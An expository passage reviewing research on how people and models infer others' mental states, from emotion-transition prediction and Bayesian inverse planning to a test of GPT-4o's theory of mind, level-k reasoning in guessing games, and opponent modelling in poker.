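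The map's use in prediction may partly shape it. *Transition dynamics shape mental state concepts* (Thornton, Rmus and colleagues, 2023) reports seven studies in which people saw sequences of made-up mental states. When one state often led to another, people came to judge the two more similar. If the same happens with real emotions, people see emotions that tend to follow each other as more alike. Thornton and colleagues had earlier suggested that someone who sees all of another person's states as similar may expect any of them to follow any other, and so find that person less predictable than herself.

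People predict a friend's emotions using more than their knowledge of the average person. As Majumdar reports in *Can people accurately predict emotions in others?*, Zidong Zhao, Thornton and Tamir asked Princeton students to rate emotion transitions for themselves, for the average student and for either a close friend or a new roommate. Students rating a close friend predicted transitions accurately, and did better than those rating a new roommate, though the new roommates improved quickly. The ratings for friends were also specific to each friend, and were not just the students' ratings for themselves or the average student repeated.

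The researchers compared these predictions with the friend's own ratings, though, not with a record of what the friend felt, so a student could score well by sharing a friend's mistaken view of himself. Better predictions were associated with closer friendships and, at the group level, with less loneliness. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* (2025) reports a similar link. Neither result shows that accurate prediction improves a friendship, because close friends also have more chances to learn about each other.

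### Placing whole minds

The three-dimensional map does not represent what a mental state is about. The belief that a ball is in the basket and the belief that it is in the box fall on the same point because both are beliefs, but an observer who confuses them will look for the person who holds the belief in the wrong place. Conway, Catmur and Bird (2019) make this criticism in *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* and propose that people place whole minds, rather than mental states, in a space of many dimensions. They call it Mind-space, after an established account of how people recognize faces by their position relative to an average face. Its dimensions might include suspiciousness, intelligence and forgetfulness, and they can be correlated, so an observer who learns that a man is suspicious also expects him to be somewhat aggressive.

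On this account, an observer estimates

**P(mental state | situation, position in Mind-space)**

In the classic false-belief test, Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to her own box. Testers count "Sally will look in the basket" as the correct answer. But if Sally is extremely suspicious of Anne, she may well look in the box first. An observer who doesn't represent how suspicious people are, or who misjudges how suspicious Sally is, will miss this, even if he understands false beliefs perfectly.

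Information about a person matters most when the situation leaves several possibilities open. Almost anyone chased by a bear is terrified, so personality adds little to the prediction. But if two people have left chocolate in a cupboard, it helps to know that one of them is very forgetful and may not look there. Conway and colleagues suggest that adding a person's position to computational models of mental-state inference would tailor those models to individuals.

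In the Mind-space account, an observer who meets a stranger starts from the average of the minds she has met, whereas in simulation theory she starts from her own mind. Her own mind is a good model only for people who are near her in the space, and she may be wrong about her own position. Someone who wrongly thinks he is average will misread the average person whenever he uses himself as the model.

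This account predicts that people will be worst at reading minds unlike those they grew up among. Getting to know a new group should improve accuracy with that group but slightly reduce it with the old one, as happens with faces, because a single space has to represent both. Spending time with extreme characters should also shift an observer's idea of what is normal, so that an ordinary colleague seems trusting after a month among very suspicious people. Each person's mind-reading ability should vary with the mind being read, because accuracy depends on how well the observer can model that particular mind.

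Some existing results fit the account by Conway and colleagues. Non-autistic people read the emotions and mental states of autistic people less accurately than those of other non-autistic people. After generous or unfair offers in a bargaining game, players respond differently to later offers, perhaps because their standard has shifted. But these results came from studies with other purposes, and Conway and colleagues call their account an introductory sketch. They don't specify what the dimensions are or how many there are, so a researcher could explain almost any difference between two observers by supposing that their spaces differ. A more demanding test would be to check whether people lose accuracy with a familiar group, as the account predicts.

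### How often people are right about a thought

The psychologist William Ickes developed a method for measuring how well people read each other's particular thoughts and feelings. He films two people talking. Each then watches the film alone, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes it down. The partner watches the same film and, at each of these points, writes a guess about what the other thought or felt. Judges score how closely each guess matches the report, and this score is called empathic accuracy.

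Ickes gave rough averages in an interview, Meet Innovators' *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?* (2011). The baseline is about 5 percent. Strangers who have just met score about 20 percent, close friends score about 30 percent, and married couples score the same as close friends or slightly higher. Hardly anyone scores above 60 percent. With 60 percent as the practical limit, strangers achieve 27 percent of the possible improvement over the baseline and close friends achieve 45 percent.

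Friendship therefore makes people noticeably better at predicting each other's thoughts, but years of marriage add little more. Part of the gain from friendship may come from what friends talk about rather than from a finer model of the friend, because thoughts about people and events they both know are easier to guess. The measure of accuracy is also imperfect, because it relies on what targets wrote down, and they may have misremembered or tidied up their thoughts.

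Researchers have had trouble identifying what makes someone good at reading minds. *Reading Between the Minds*, a study of how people use stereotypes in this task, divided the variation in accuracy among the person guessing, the person being read and the individual thought. Most of it came from differences among the thoughts of a single person. Someone who guesses one of a friend's thoughts correctly may miss the next completely, so an average score is a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular guess.

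Greater accuracy is not always an advantage, either. *Reading thoughts and feelings in other people* (Blanke and Riediger, 2019) cites a study of couples by Simpson and colleagues (1995), which found that in situations that threatened the relationship, less accurate partners were more satisfied with it. The finding is only a correlation, but someone who wants to stay with her partner may gain nothing from knowing exactly how attractive he finds someone else.

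### Imagining and asking

People who want to understand someone better are often told to imagine themselves in that person's position. This should help if they already have the information they need but fail to use it. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested the advice in 25 experiments, comparing the accuracy of participants told to adopt another person's perspective with that of participants given no such instruction. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling lies from truth and predicting a spouse's preferences.

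The instruction made people less egocentric, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy on any of this. Earlier experiments had often confused the two, though a person can stop assuming that others think as she does and still not know what they think. In the last experiment, participants who talked to the other person about the questions beforehand became more accurate. Eyal and colleagues conclude that people need new information to understand someone better, and that thinking harder about what they already know isn't enough.

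According to the review *Through a looking glass darkly*, asking someone directly is the most widely effective way to judge their mental states more accurately, while taking their perspective or paying closer attention to their behaviour helps only in very specific circumstances. People also seem largely unable to tell when they are using an effective method. But asking requires the other person to be available, honest and aware of the answer.

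Imagining another person's perspective can change how people behave toward each other without helping them predict each other any better. Nautilus' *Taking Another Person's Perspective Doesn't Help You Understand Them* notes that it makes people less reliant on stereotypes and more likely to empathize. But Epley, in *Be Mindwise*, warns that in a conflict it can drive opposing sides further apart.

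### Why the models stay coarse

The simplest explanation for why people's models of each other are coarse is that they lack information. People feel their own tiredness and hunger directly, and have a lifetime of experience with themselves. Asking others works because it supplies some of the missing information. Friends' better scores and new roommates' rapid improvement also support this explanation.

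People may also care less about others' states and so put less effort into telling them apart. The granularity studies can't rule this out. In Study 4, participants rated how similar, familiar and close each person was, and the three ratings were very highly correlated (an average of 0.89), so the effect of knowing someone well can't be separated from that of caring about them. In other experiments, participants who followed an instruction to imagine another's perspective presumably gave that person more thought but were no more accurate, which is some evidence against low motivation as the main limit on accuracy. But those experiments measured accuracy, and trying harder might lead people to draw more distinctions without getting more of them right.

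Representing other people's states coarsely may also be a sensible way to save effort. The states that lost the most distinctness when attributed to other people were quiet ones such as peacefulness, relaxation, weariness and sleepiness. Thornton and colleagues suggest that these have little bearing on social life, so there may be little reason to separate them in others. For example, a host whose guest is yawning should end the evening whether the guest is sleepy or weary. If the host himself is yawning, the difference may matter more, since a night's sleep will cure sleepiness but perhaps not weariness. However, quiet states also have fewer outward signs, so a lack of information would produce the same pattern.

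Economy and missing information are compatible explanations, because drawing fewer distinctions often improves prediction when observations are few. Thornton and colleagues propose an experiment that would help measure how much missing information contributes. Researchers would tell participants everything that another person is thinking, then test whether they distinguish that person's states as sharply as their own. If participants still distinguish the other person's states less sharply, missing information can't be the whole explanation.

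## Inferring beliefs and goals from what someone does

An observer who can't ask someone what they think may still learn a lot by watching what they do. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) studied how people do this by showing them animations of a student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit his campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

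People who watched the animation judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot, even though that truck never appears. An observer who assumed only that people take the shortest route to what they want could not explain his path, because it is not the shortest route to either truck on campus.

### Planning in reverse

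A planner starts with beliefs and desires and works out what to do. The observer has to go the other way, from the action to the beliefs and desires behind it, so psychologists call this inverse planning. An earlier paper, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), *Action understanding as inverse planning*, set out the idea. The 2017 model works in four steps:

1. List the combinations of beliefs and desires the student might have, and give each a starting probability.
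2. For each combination, work out what he would see along the way and how it would change his beliefs.
3. Work out how likely someone with those beliefs and desires would be to take the observed path if he planned well. Every step has a small cost, so a detour needs a reason.
4. Multiply each result by its starting probability, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

The last step is Bayes' rule. For a single action A, the calculation is

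**P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) · P(B₁ | V, B₀) · P(V | S) · P(B₀, D, S)**

where S is the situation, V is what the student sees in it, B₀ and B₁ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, and D is his desires. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

The following example uses made-up numbers. Suppose the student expects either the Mexican or the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and may rank the three trucks in any of six orders. The observer starts by treating the twelve combinations as equally likely, at 8.3 percent each. At each of his two decisions, the student goes for the truck he prefers with probability 0.9. So he walks past the Korean truck with probability 0.9 if he prefers the truck he expects in the far spot, and 0.1 if he doesn't. After seeing the Lebanese truck, he turns back with probability 0.9 if he prefers Korean to Lebanese food, and 0.1 if he doesn't. The table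 multiplies the two probabilities for each combination.

| His ranking | Expected the Mexican truck | Expected the Lebanese truck |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican, Korean, Lebanese | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Mexican, Lebanese, Korean | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Korean, Mexican, Lebanese | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Korean, Lebanese, Mexican | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
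| Lebanese, Mexican, Korean | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Lebanese, Korean, Mexican | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The twelve products add up to 1.72, so the combination that people settled on has a probability of 0.81/1.72, or 47 percent. No other combination has more than about 5 percent. The probability that he expected the Mexican truck rises from 50 to 69 percent. Nearly all of this increase comes from one row, because a man who ranks the trucks in that order had little reason to walk round the building unless he hoped to find the Mexican truck there.

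The observer has to infer the belief and the desire together. Suppose she later learns that he had expected the Lebanese truck all along. Every figure in the right-hand column is 0.09, so the path gives her no information about his tastes, and the probability that he likes Mexican food best drops from 63 percent to the one in three she started with.

### How well the model matched people

In the first experiment, 16 people watched 73 scenarios and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of the full model and three simpler ones. The first simpler model assumed that the student already knew where every truck was. The second ignored the effort of walking. The third attributed no mental states to him and used ten fitted weights to turn cues, such as movement towards a truck,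 directly into ratings. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model made it worse at matching what people said about desires, as the small example would lead us to expect. The movement cues did about as well as the full model on beliefs, but their predictions mostly fell into two clusters and missed the differences within each.

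Much of the full model's detail was unnecessary for predicting people's desire ratings. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, according to how many trucks were present and what the student did, and the scenarios within a type differ only in details such as the length of a wall. Averaging the model's predictions within each type gave a correlation of 0.95 with people's desire ratings, and using its predictions for individual scenarios did not reliably improve the fit. The individual predictions helped somewhat with belief ratings, which did vary with the layout.

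In a second experiment, 176 people saw the path of someone looking for his favourite food cart and had to work out where each of the three carts stood, without seeing the carts themselves. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the model without false beliefs and 0.46 for the model that ignored the effort of walking. Movement cues reached 0.61 but now needed 48 fitted weights. An observer can thus use a model of someone's mind to infer things that only that person can see.

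All these figures measure agreement with human observers. The student was an animated triangle, so nobody could check whether the observers were right about him. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may expect others to plan rationally even in areas where they don't, in which case a model could match observers perfectly and share their mistakes.

### Why the full calculation is expensive

The number of combinations grows quickly. In the second experiment, the three carts could stand in six arrangements, and each of the two better carts could be open or closed, which makes 24 possible worlds. If there were four carts and four places to put them, and every cart but the worst could be open or closed, there would be 192 worlds. With five carts and five places, there would be 1,920. The observer must also consider many initial beliefs about those worlds and work out what a good planner would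 do for every combination.

Computer scientists call that planning problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner must choose a series of actions without knowing the full state of the world. Baker and colleagues note that finding the best plan is intractable in general, so no practical method can be relied on to solve every large case. They used approximations even for their small campus. Good approximate methods exist for some problems with millions of states.

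They therefore don't claim that people consider every combination. An observer could save effort by starting with no view about the student's beliefs, inferring his desires from the whole path, and then using those desires to work out what he must have believed at the start. Her conclusions about his beliefs and desires would still depend on each other.

### Starting simple and switching

Another way to save effort is to use a crude model until it fails. Pöppel and Kopp (2019) tested this on real behaviour in *Satisficing Mentalizing*. ("Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for a good enough option.) They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through small mazes and recorded 687 complete paths. In one condition, participants saw the whole maze and its single exit. In another, they saw the maze with four exits and had to find one of a given colour, but each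 exit's colour stayed hidden until it came into view. In a third, they saw the exit, but only the part of the maze within three squares of the figure.

The full model allows for four possible goals, 24 arrangements of the exits and two states of knowledge about the maze, or 192 combinations in all. This is already a drastic simplification, because a grid of 13 by 20 squares has about 1.85 × 10⁷⁸ possible layouts of walls. Pöppel and Kopp therefore let the walker either know the maze or assume that every unseen square is open. Each of their three specialised models fixes some of the remaining possibilities in advance. The simplest assumes that the walker knows everything the observer knows, much as a monkey does if it can only attribute knowledge, so the model only has to infer which exit he wants.

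The switching scheme starts with this simplest model and keeps a running total of surprise. Each step adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a step with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 and one with a probability of 0.05 adds 3. When the total passes 20, the scheme scores the path so far with all three specialised models and adopts the best. It also raises the threshold by half to avoid constant rescoring. On one path it changed models at step 34, and on another at step 21. When participants had seen everything, it usually kept the model it started with.

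The table gives the average surprise per path, where lower is better, and the average computing time.

| Model | Saw everything | Exit colours hidden | Maze hidden | All paths | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |
| Walker knows maze and exits | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 47.8 | 1.2 |
| Walker knows maze only | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 49.0 | 1.5 |
| Walker knows exits only | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 45.6 | 1.4 |
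| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 34.2 | 2.6 |

When participants had seen everything, the simplest model beat the full one by about 15 points. On a path of 50 steps, that means the simplest model gave each actual step about 1.35 times as much probability. The full model did worse because it allowed for so many possibilities that almost any step was plausible. But the simplest model did very badly when its assumption was false, and over all paths the full model beat each of the specialised ones. Someone who had to use one model throughout would do best with the full one, if the extra time didn't matter.

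The switching scheme had the best average in every column and ran about 13 times faster than the full model, but its accuracy is probably overstated. Pöppel and Kopp explain that its score for a path is identical to that of the model it ends on. The score therefore seems to include that model's predictions for early steps, even though the scheme had used another model to predict them. An observer predicting in real time couldn't replace the bad predictions that prompted the switch. This problem doesn't affect the time saved or the comparison between the full model and the specialised ones.

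The surprise measure has a weakness too. If two routes are equally good, the model gives each next step a probability of at most 0.5, so total surprise rises even when the walker does exactly what the model predicts. Long mazes therefore led to more reconsideration. Pöppel and Kopp also tried a measure that compares each step only with the most likely step, and the differences between the models stayed much the same.

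Pöppel and Kopp measured accuracy and computing time, but not how useful the predictions would be. A computer assistant that only has to decide whether to offer a walker directions may not need to know why he is lost. They cite Pynadath and Marsella's earlier argument that the exact mental state may not matter as long as the system still chooses the best action.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, propose a similar economy for beliefs. In their account, an observer considers candidate explanations one at a time, gives each a score f between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the behaviour, and stops once her confidence is high enough. One rule for confidence is

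**C = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) ⋯ (1 − fₙ)**

Two candidates that each score 0.7 raise the confidence C to 0.91, even though the observer can't tell which of them is right. Gurney and Marsella accept this, and say that C measures only whether the behaviour makes sense. They also want a model to explain where beliefs come from. The food-truck model can infer that the student expected the Mexican truck, but not that a friend had told him it was coming. Gurney and Marsella have formally specified their proposal and written a working program, but they have not yet tested it on people.

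### Mistakes and kinds of mind

Real people don't always choose the best action, and a model that assumed they did would have to rule out an explanation after a single wrong step. Baker and colleagues and Pöppel and Kopp both avoid this by letting the planner make mistakes. If U(a) is how good an action is for him, he chooses it with probability

**P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(a′))**

where the sum runs over all the actions open to him. If β is 0 he chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably he picks the best action. The value that best fitted observers' ratings in the first food-truck experiment was 2.5. With two options, this gives the better one a probability of 0.9 when it is ahead by 0.88 units of utility.

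Under the formula, mistakes are random slips, and worse mistakes are rarer. But some mistakes are systematic. In one maze, almost everyone who couldn't see the layout walked into the same dead end, because it led towards the exit. Changing β would not explain this, but the model in which the walker treats unseen squares as open does, because he plans well from a mistaken idea of the layout.

The observer may also be unsure what kind of planner she is watching, or whether he is planning at all. Suppose the student on campus might be a wanderer, who picks between two options with equal probability at each decision. A wanderer would produce the observed path with probability 0.25. A planner would produce it with a probability of only 0.14, averaged over the twelve combinations in the earlier table, because most planners would have no reason to go out and come back. If wanderers and planners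 are equally common, seeing the path raises the probability that he is a wanderer to 64 percent. The probability of the leading explanation, that he wanted Mexican food and expected to find it, falls from 47 to 22 percent. If only one person in ten is a wanderer, the probability of that explanation falls only to 41 percent.

An observer can draw detailed conclusions about someone's beliefs only when confident that the person is acting sensibly. Dennett observed that people revise their view of what someone knows or wants before they doubt his rationality, and an observer who thinks wanderers are rare will do the same. Baker and colleagues' main model does not allow for wanderers, and they excluded from their analysis five scenarios in which the student behaved as no rational student would.

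The switching scheme also infers a kind of mind, but recognises only three. A finer approach learns the kinds from data. Pöppel and Kopp describe a neural network that Rabinowitz and colleagues built in 2018. It condenses an agent's behaviour into a few numbers representing its character and current mental state, and uses them to predict the agent's next move. The network needed so much training data from artificial agents that Pöppel and Kopp considered it unusable for human behaviour at the time.

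### Do language models have a causal model of minds?

Inverse planning uses the same model to predict actions from mental states and to infer mental states from actions. Psychologists at Yale have tested language models for this, since the models do well on many standard theory-of-mind tasks. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that good answers alone don't show that a system has a theory of mind. They say it should also have a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, though that model may differ from a human one.

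Researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to predict which of two containers a man who wants a piece of fruit will open. A closed box is beside him and a covered basket is about fifty steps away, and each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what the containers hold, what he believes they hold and which fruits he likes. A rational man walks to the basket only if he believes that the box holds no fruit he likes and that the basket holds some, which is the case in 36 of the story's 243 versions.

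GPT-4o agreed with this rational rule in 87 percent of cases, according to the conference version of the paper, which has the same title (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025). Always answering "box" would have scored 85 percent, but GPT-4o predicted the box only 74 percent of the time. These percentages imply that it correctly predicted the man would cross the room in 34 of the 36 cases where he should, and wrongly predicted he would cross in 29 others.

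The researchers then replaced the fruit with films. A man at a festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and each is an action film, a romance or both. Agreement fell to 60 percent. The figures suggest that GPT-4o found all 36 cases in which he should wait, but also had him wait in 97 others, as if an extra 85 minutes hardly mattered. Muchovej and colleagues also suspect that the drop came from replacing effort with waiting time. The two stories are not quite logically equivalent, although the researchers say they are. A man who dislikes apples can take just an orange from a mixed box, but if he dislikes action he can't watch only the romance in a mixed film. This difference affects a small share of the cases and can't account for most of the drop.

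They also asked GPT-4o to infer the man's beliefs, desires or both from his actions. The table shows how closely its answers in one story matched those in the other, and how often GPT-4o would predict the man's action from the mental states it had inferred.

| | Beliefs | Desires | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two stories | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Inferred states yield the action (fruit) | 78% | 58% | 56% |
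| Inferred states yield the action (films) | 81% | 83% | 89% |

The percentages come from a lenient check, because there are only two actions and many mental states would lead to each. A stricter check applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own action predictions and compares the result with the mental states it infers when asked directly. A system that consistently assumed people seek out the food they hate would pass this check, because it tests only coherence. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's inferences had no positive correlation with its predictions in the fruit story. In the film story, the correlation was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

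This is good evidence that GPT-4o did not use the same model of minds to predict behaviour and to explain it. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the researchers tested only one version of GPT-4o, from May 2024, and their method works only on systems that reveal the probabilities of their next words. They compared GPT-4o's answers with a set of rules, so the agreement figures don't show how consistent people would be if they answered hundreds of such questions in both stories.

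The high correlation for beliefs is also hard to interpret, because the prompts for those questions state what is really in the containers or what films are showing, so GPT-4o could have given matching answers by repeating the facts. Other work looks for belief tracking inside language models. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters change the state of objects, sometimes without the other knowing. They found a mechanism that links each character to an object and its state, and retrieves the link when a question requires it. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, report evidence that language models use some of the same mechanisms to reason about minds and to work out what speakers mean. A model could have such mechanisms and still fail the Yale test, because tracking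 what a character believes doesn't require predicting what he will do as a result.

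## Guessing games, hide-and-seek and poker

Unlike the student looking for lunch, players in a game have reason to care what others expect them to do, because their opponents are making predictions too. The depth of a model therefore matters here as well as its grain.

Economists often study depth with a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The game is called the beauty contest because John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which people guess which faces others will find most beautiful.

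Even if everyone else picked 100, the winning number could not be above 67. If all the players work this out, nobody picks more than 67, so the winning number can't be above 45, and repeating the argument brings it down to 0. Everyone picking 0 is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. But Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that when real groups play for the first time, the average is usually between 20 and 35. If the average is 30, the winning number is 20, and someone who picks 0 will probably lose.

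### Levels of reasoning

Rosemarie Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) helped introduce level-k models, in which each player assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than they do. Level-0 players pick at random, so their guesses average 50. A level-1 player expects that average and picks two-thirds of it, 33.3. A level-2 player expects everyone to pick 33.3 and picks 22.2, and a level-3 player picks 14.8.

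Camerer and colleagues give players a finer picture of the group, which they call a cognitive hierarchy. Someone who takes k steps believes that the others are spread over all the lower levels, in their true proportions, but overlooks anyone who thinks as far as she does or further. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

**f(k) = e^(−τ) · τᵏ / k!**

where τ is the average number of steps. Suppose τ is 1.5. For every player who takes no steps there are then 1.5 who take one, so a two-step thinker believes that 40 percent of the others pick at random and 60 percent pick 33.3. She expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and picks 26.7.

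The table gives the guesses under both models when τ is 1.5. The last row is the winning number if everyone plays as the column describes.

| Steps | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive-hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Winning number | | 20.2 | 22.3 |

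In the level-k column, players who reason two steps do best. Three-step players miss the winning number by more than 5 and four-step players by more than 10, because most of the group reasons less deeply than these players assume. In the cognitive-hierarchy column, each further step brings a player closer to the winning number, though by less each time. Reasoning more deeply than one's opponents therefore loses if a player holds the coarse belief that they are all just one step behind, but does no harm if the player knows how the levels are distributed.

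The two models are the extremes of one formula in *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026). A player at level k multiplies the share of players at each lower level h by p^(k−h), then rescales the results so they add up to 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the cognitive hierarchy, and as p approaches 0, it gives level-k. With p at 0.5, the two-step thinker in the example would pick 25.

### How deeply people reason

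Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of data from the guessing game and found a median τ of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games of various kinds, and the team suggests 1.5 as a general estimate. People's most common guesses match levels 1 and 2, while advanced game theorists guess closer to 0, according to *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025). These figures describe how people play a game that is new to them. When the same group plays repeatedly, its average guess moves close to 0, so a player who kept picking 22 would soon start to lose.

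Camerer and colleagues also estimated the share of players at each of the first seven levels separately. In four of the five data sets they examined, the coarser description using the single number τ fitted almost as well, with a loss of less than 1 percent in log likelihood, a standard measure of fit. They think the shares fall at higher levels because each extra step puts more strain on working memory.

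People's guesses alone don't show which beliefs they hold, since a level-k version fits the guesses about as well. Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017), in *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, therefore asked some participants to predict how others had played. These participants often expected a few people to play naively and others to best-respond to naive play, so they thought of the group as a mixture. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* concludes that such models often predict people's first responses to a game better than equilibrium does.

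In a guessing game with only two players, neither needs a model of the other. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 never loses. Camerer and colleagues report that people pick 0 more often with two players than with three, but much less often than their model predicts. Experimenters can therefore use the two-player game to find people who reason well about strategy, as in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025).

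### Players who lump situations together

First-time guessers haven't yet seen how the others play. Philippe Jehiel's *Analogy-based expectation equilibrium* (2005) describes players who have plenty of experience but keep coarse records of it. Each player sorts the situations in which others act into "analogy classes" and knows only how others behave on average across each class. She chooses the best action for each situation as if others always followed that average. In equilibrium, her averages are correct, with each situation weighted by how often it comes up.

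Suppose an employee can ask her manager for a favour each week, and busy and quiet weeks are equally common. The manager does best by agreeing in every quiet week and refusing in every busy one. Asking is worth 10 to her if he agrees, −6 if he refuses, and 0 if she doesn't ask. If she lumps all weeks together, she expects him to agree half the time, so asking is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. She therefore asks every week, he agrees in half of them, and she gains an average of 2 a week, as she expected. If she told the weeks apart, she would ask only in quiet ones and gain an average of 5 a week. By the earlier formula for the value of detail, the distinction is worth 3 a week before subtracting the effort of making it.

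More experience won't correct her mistake as long as she keeps her records this way, because every new week confirms the average. Keeping records this way can also make her easy to deceive. A supplier who is honest about many small orders can cheat a customer on one large order if the customer puts them all in the same class. *A Theory of Deception* (David Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010) develops the idea that coarse expectations make deception possible.

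Jehiel's theory takes the analogy classes as given, so a researcher can choose classes that happen to fit the behaviour. The theory is most convincing when separate evidence shows how people sort their experience, such as the categories in a firm's sales records.

### What an opponent model earns and risks

A player who acts on a model of an opponent also becomes easier to predict. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random a third of the time, which earns 0 on average against anyone. If an opponent instead picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who always picks paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, earning 0.25 a round on average.

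A more precise estimate of the opponent's habits wouldn't increase these winnings, because paper is the best choice for anyone who knows that rock is clearly the favourite and that the other two are about equally common. But an opponent who foresees paper can switch to scissors and win 1 a round. If the opponent has done so with probability q, always playing paper earns an average of 0.25(1 − q) − q a round, which is positive only when q is below 20 percent.

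A player can limit this risk by moving only part of the way from equilibrium to the best response. The player sets a limit on the average loss per round against an opponent who knows their mix, and the table shows which mix earns the most from the rock-lover within that limit.

| Most the player can lose | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Earns from the rock-lover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |
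| 0.10 | 33% | 43% | 23% | 0.05 |
| 0.33 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.25 |

The third mix earns two-thirds of the possible winnings with a third of the risk. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling developed a way to find such compromises in poker. They assume that the opponent follows the model with some fixed probability and otherwise plays as well as possible, then solve for the best strategy against such an opponent. The higher they set the probability, the more the strategy exploits the model and the more it can lose if the model is wrong.

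Another method is to risk only what the opponent has given away. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2012) use the term "gift" for a mistake that lowers the opponent's expected payoff even against equilibrium play. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option that lost to the other three. An opponent who picked it would give away 1, and the player could then risk up to 1 on exploiting a suspected habit and still expect to do at least as well as by playing the equilibrium throughout. A player can't safely risk winnings that came from luck. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every option earns 0 on average against equilibrium play, so a player can't exploit the rock-lover without some risk.

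### Winning at poker without opponent models

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) describes Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Sandholm that beat professionals without modelling any of them as individuals. It played six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which each player holds two hidden cards and can bet any amount up to all of their chips.

Pluribus first learned a general strategy, the "blueprint", by playing against copies of itself for eight days, without any records of human games. After each hand, it calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, and made the actions that would have done better more likely in future. During a game, Pluribus improved on the blueprint by searching a few moves ahead. Where each search stopped, it allowed for every player continuing in any of four ways: following the blueprint, or a version of it that leaned towards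 folding, calling or raising.

Pluribus used the same model for every opponent. It worked out which cards they might hold by assuming they played its own strategy, much as a person might predict others by simulation without adjusting for who they are. It also calculated what it would do with every hand it might have, so that its bets wouldn't reveal its cards.

In the main test, five professionals at a time played 10,000 hands against Pluribus over twelve days. Pluribus won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from this figure. The professionals could look for weaknesses in how Pluribus played, but Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents.

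The result is stronger than one would expect from theory. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy guarantees that a player won't lose on average. That guarantee doesn't hold with six players, and Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus played an equilibrium. The test also didn't include a version of Pluribus that adapted to each professional, so it doesn't show how much more such a version would have won.

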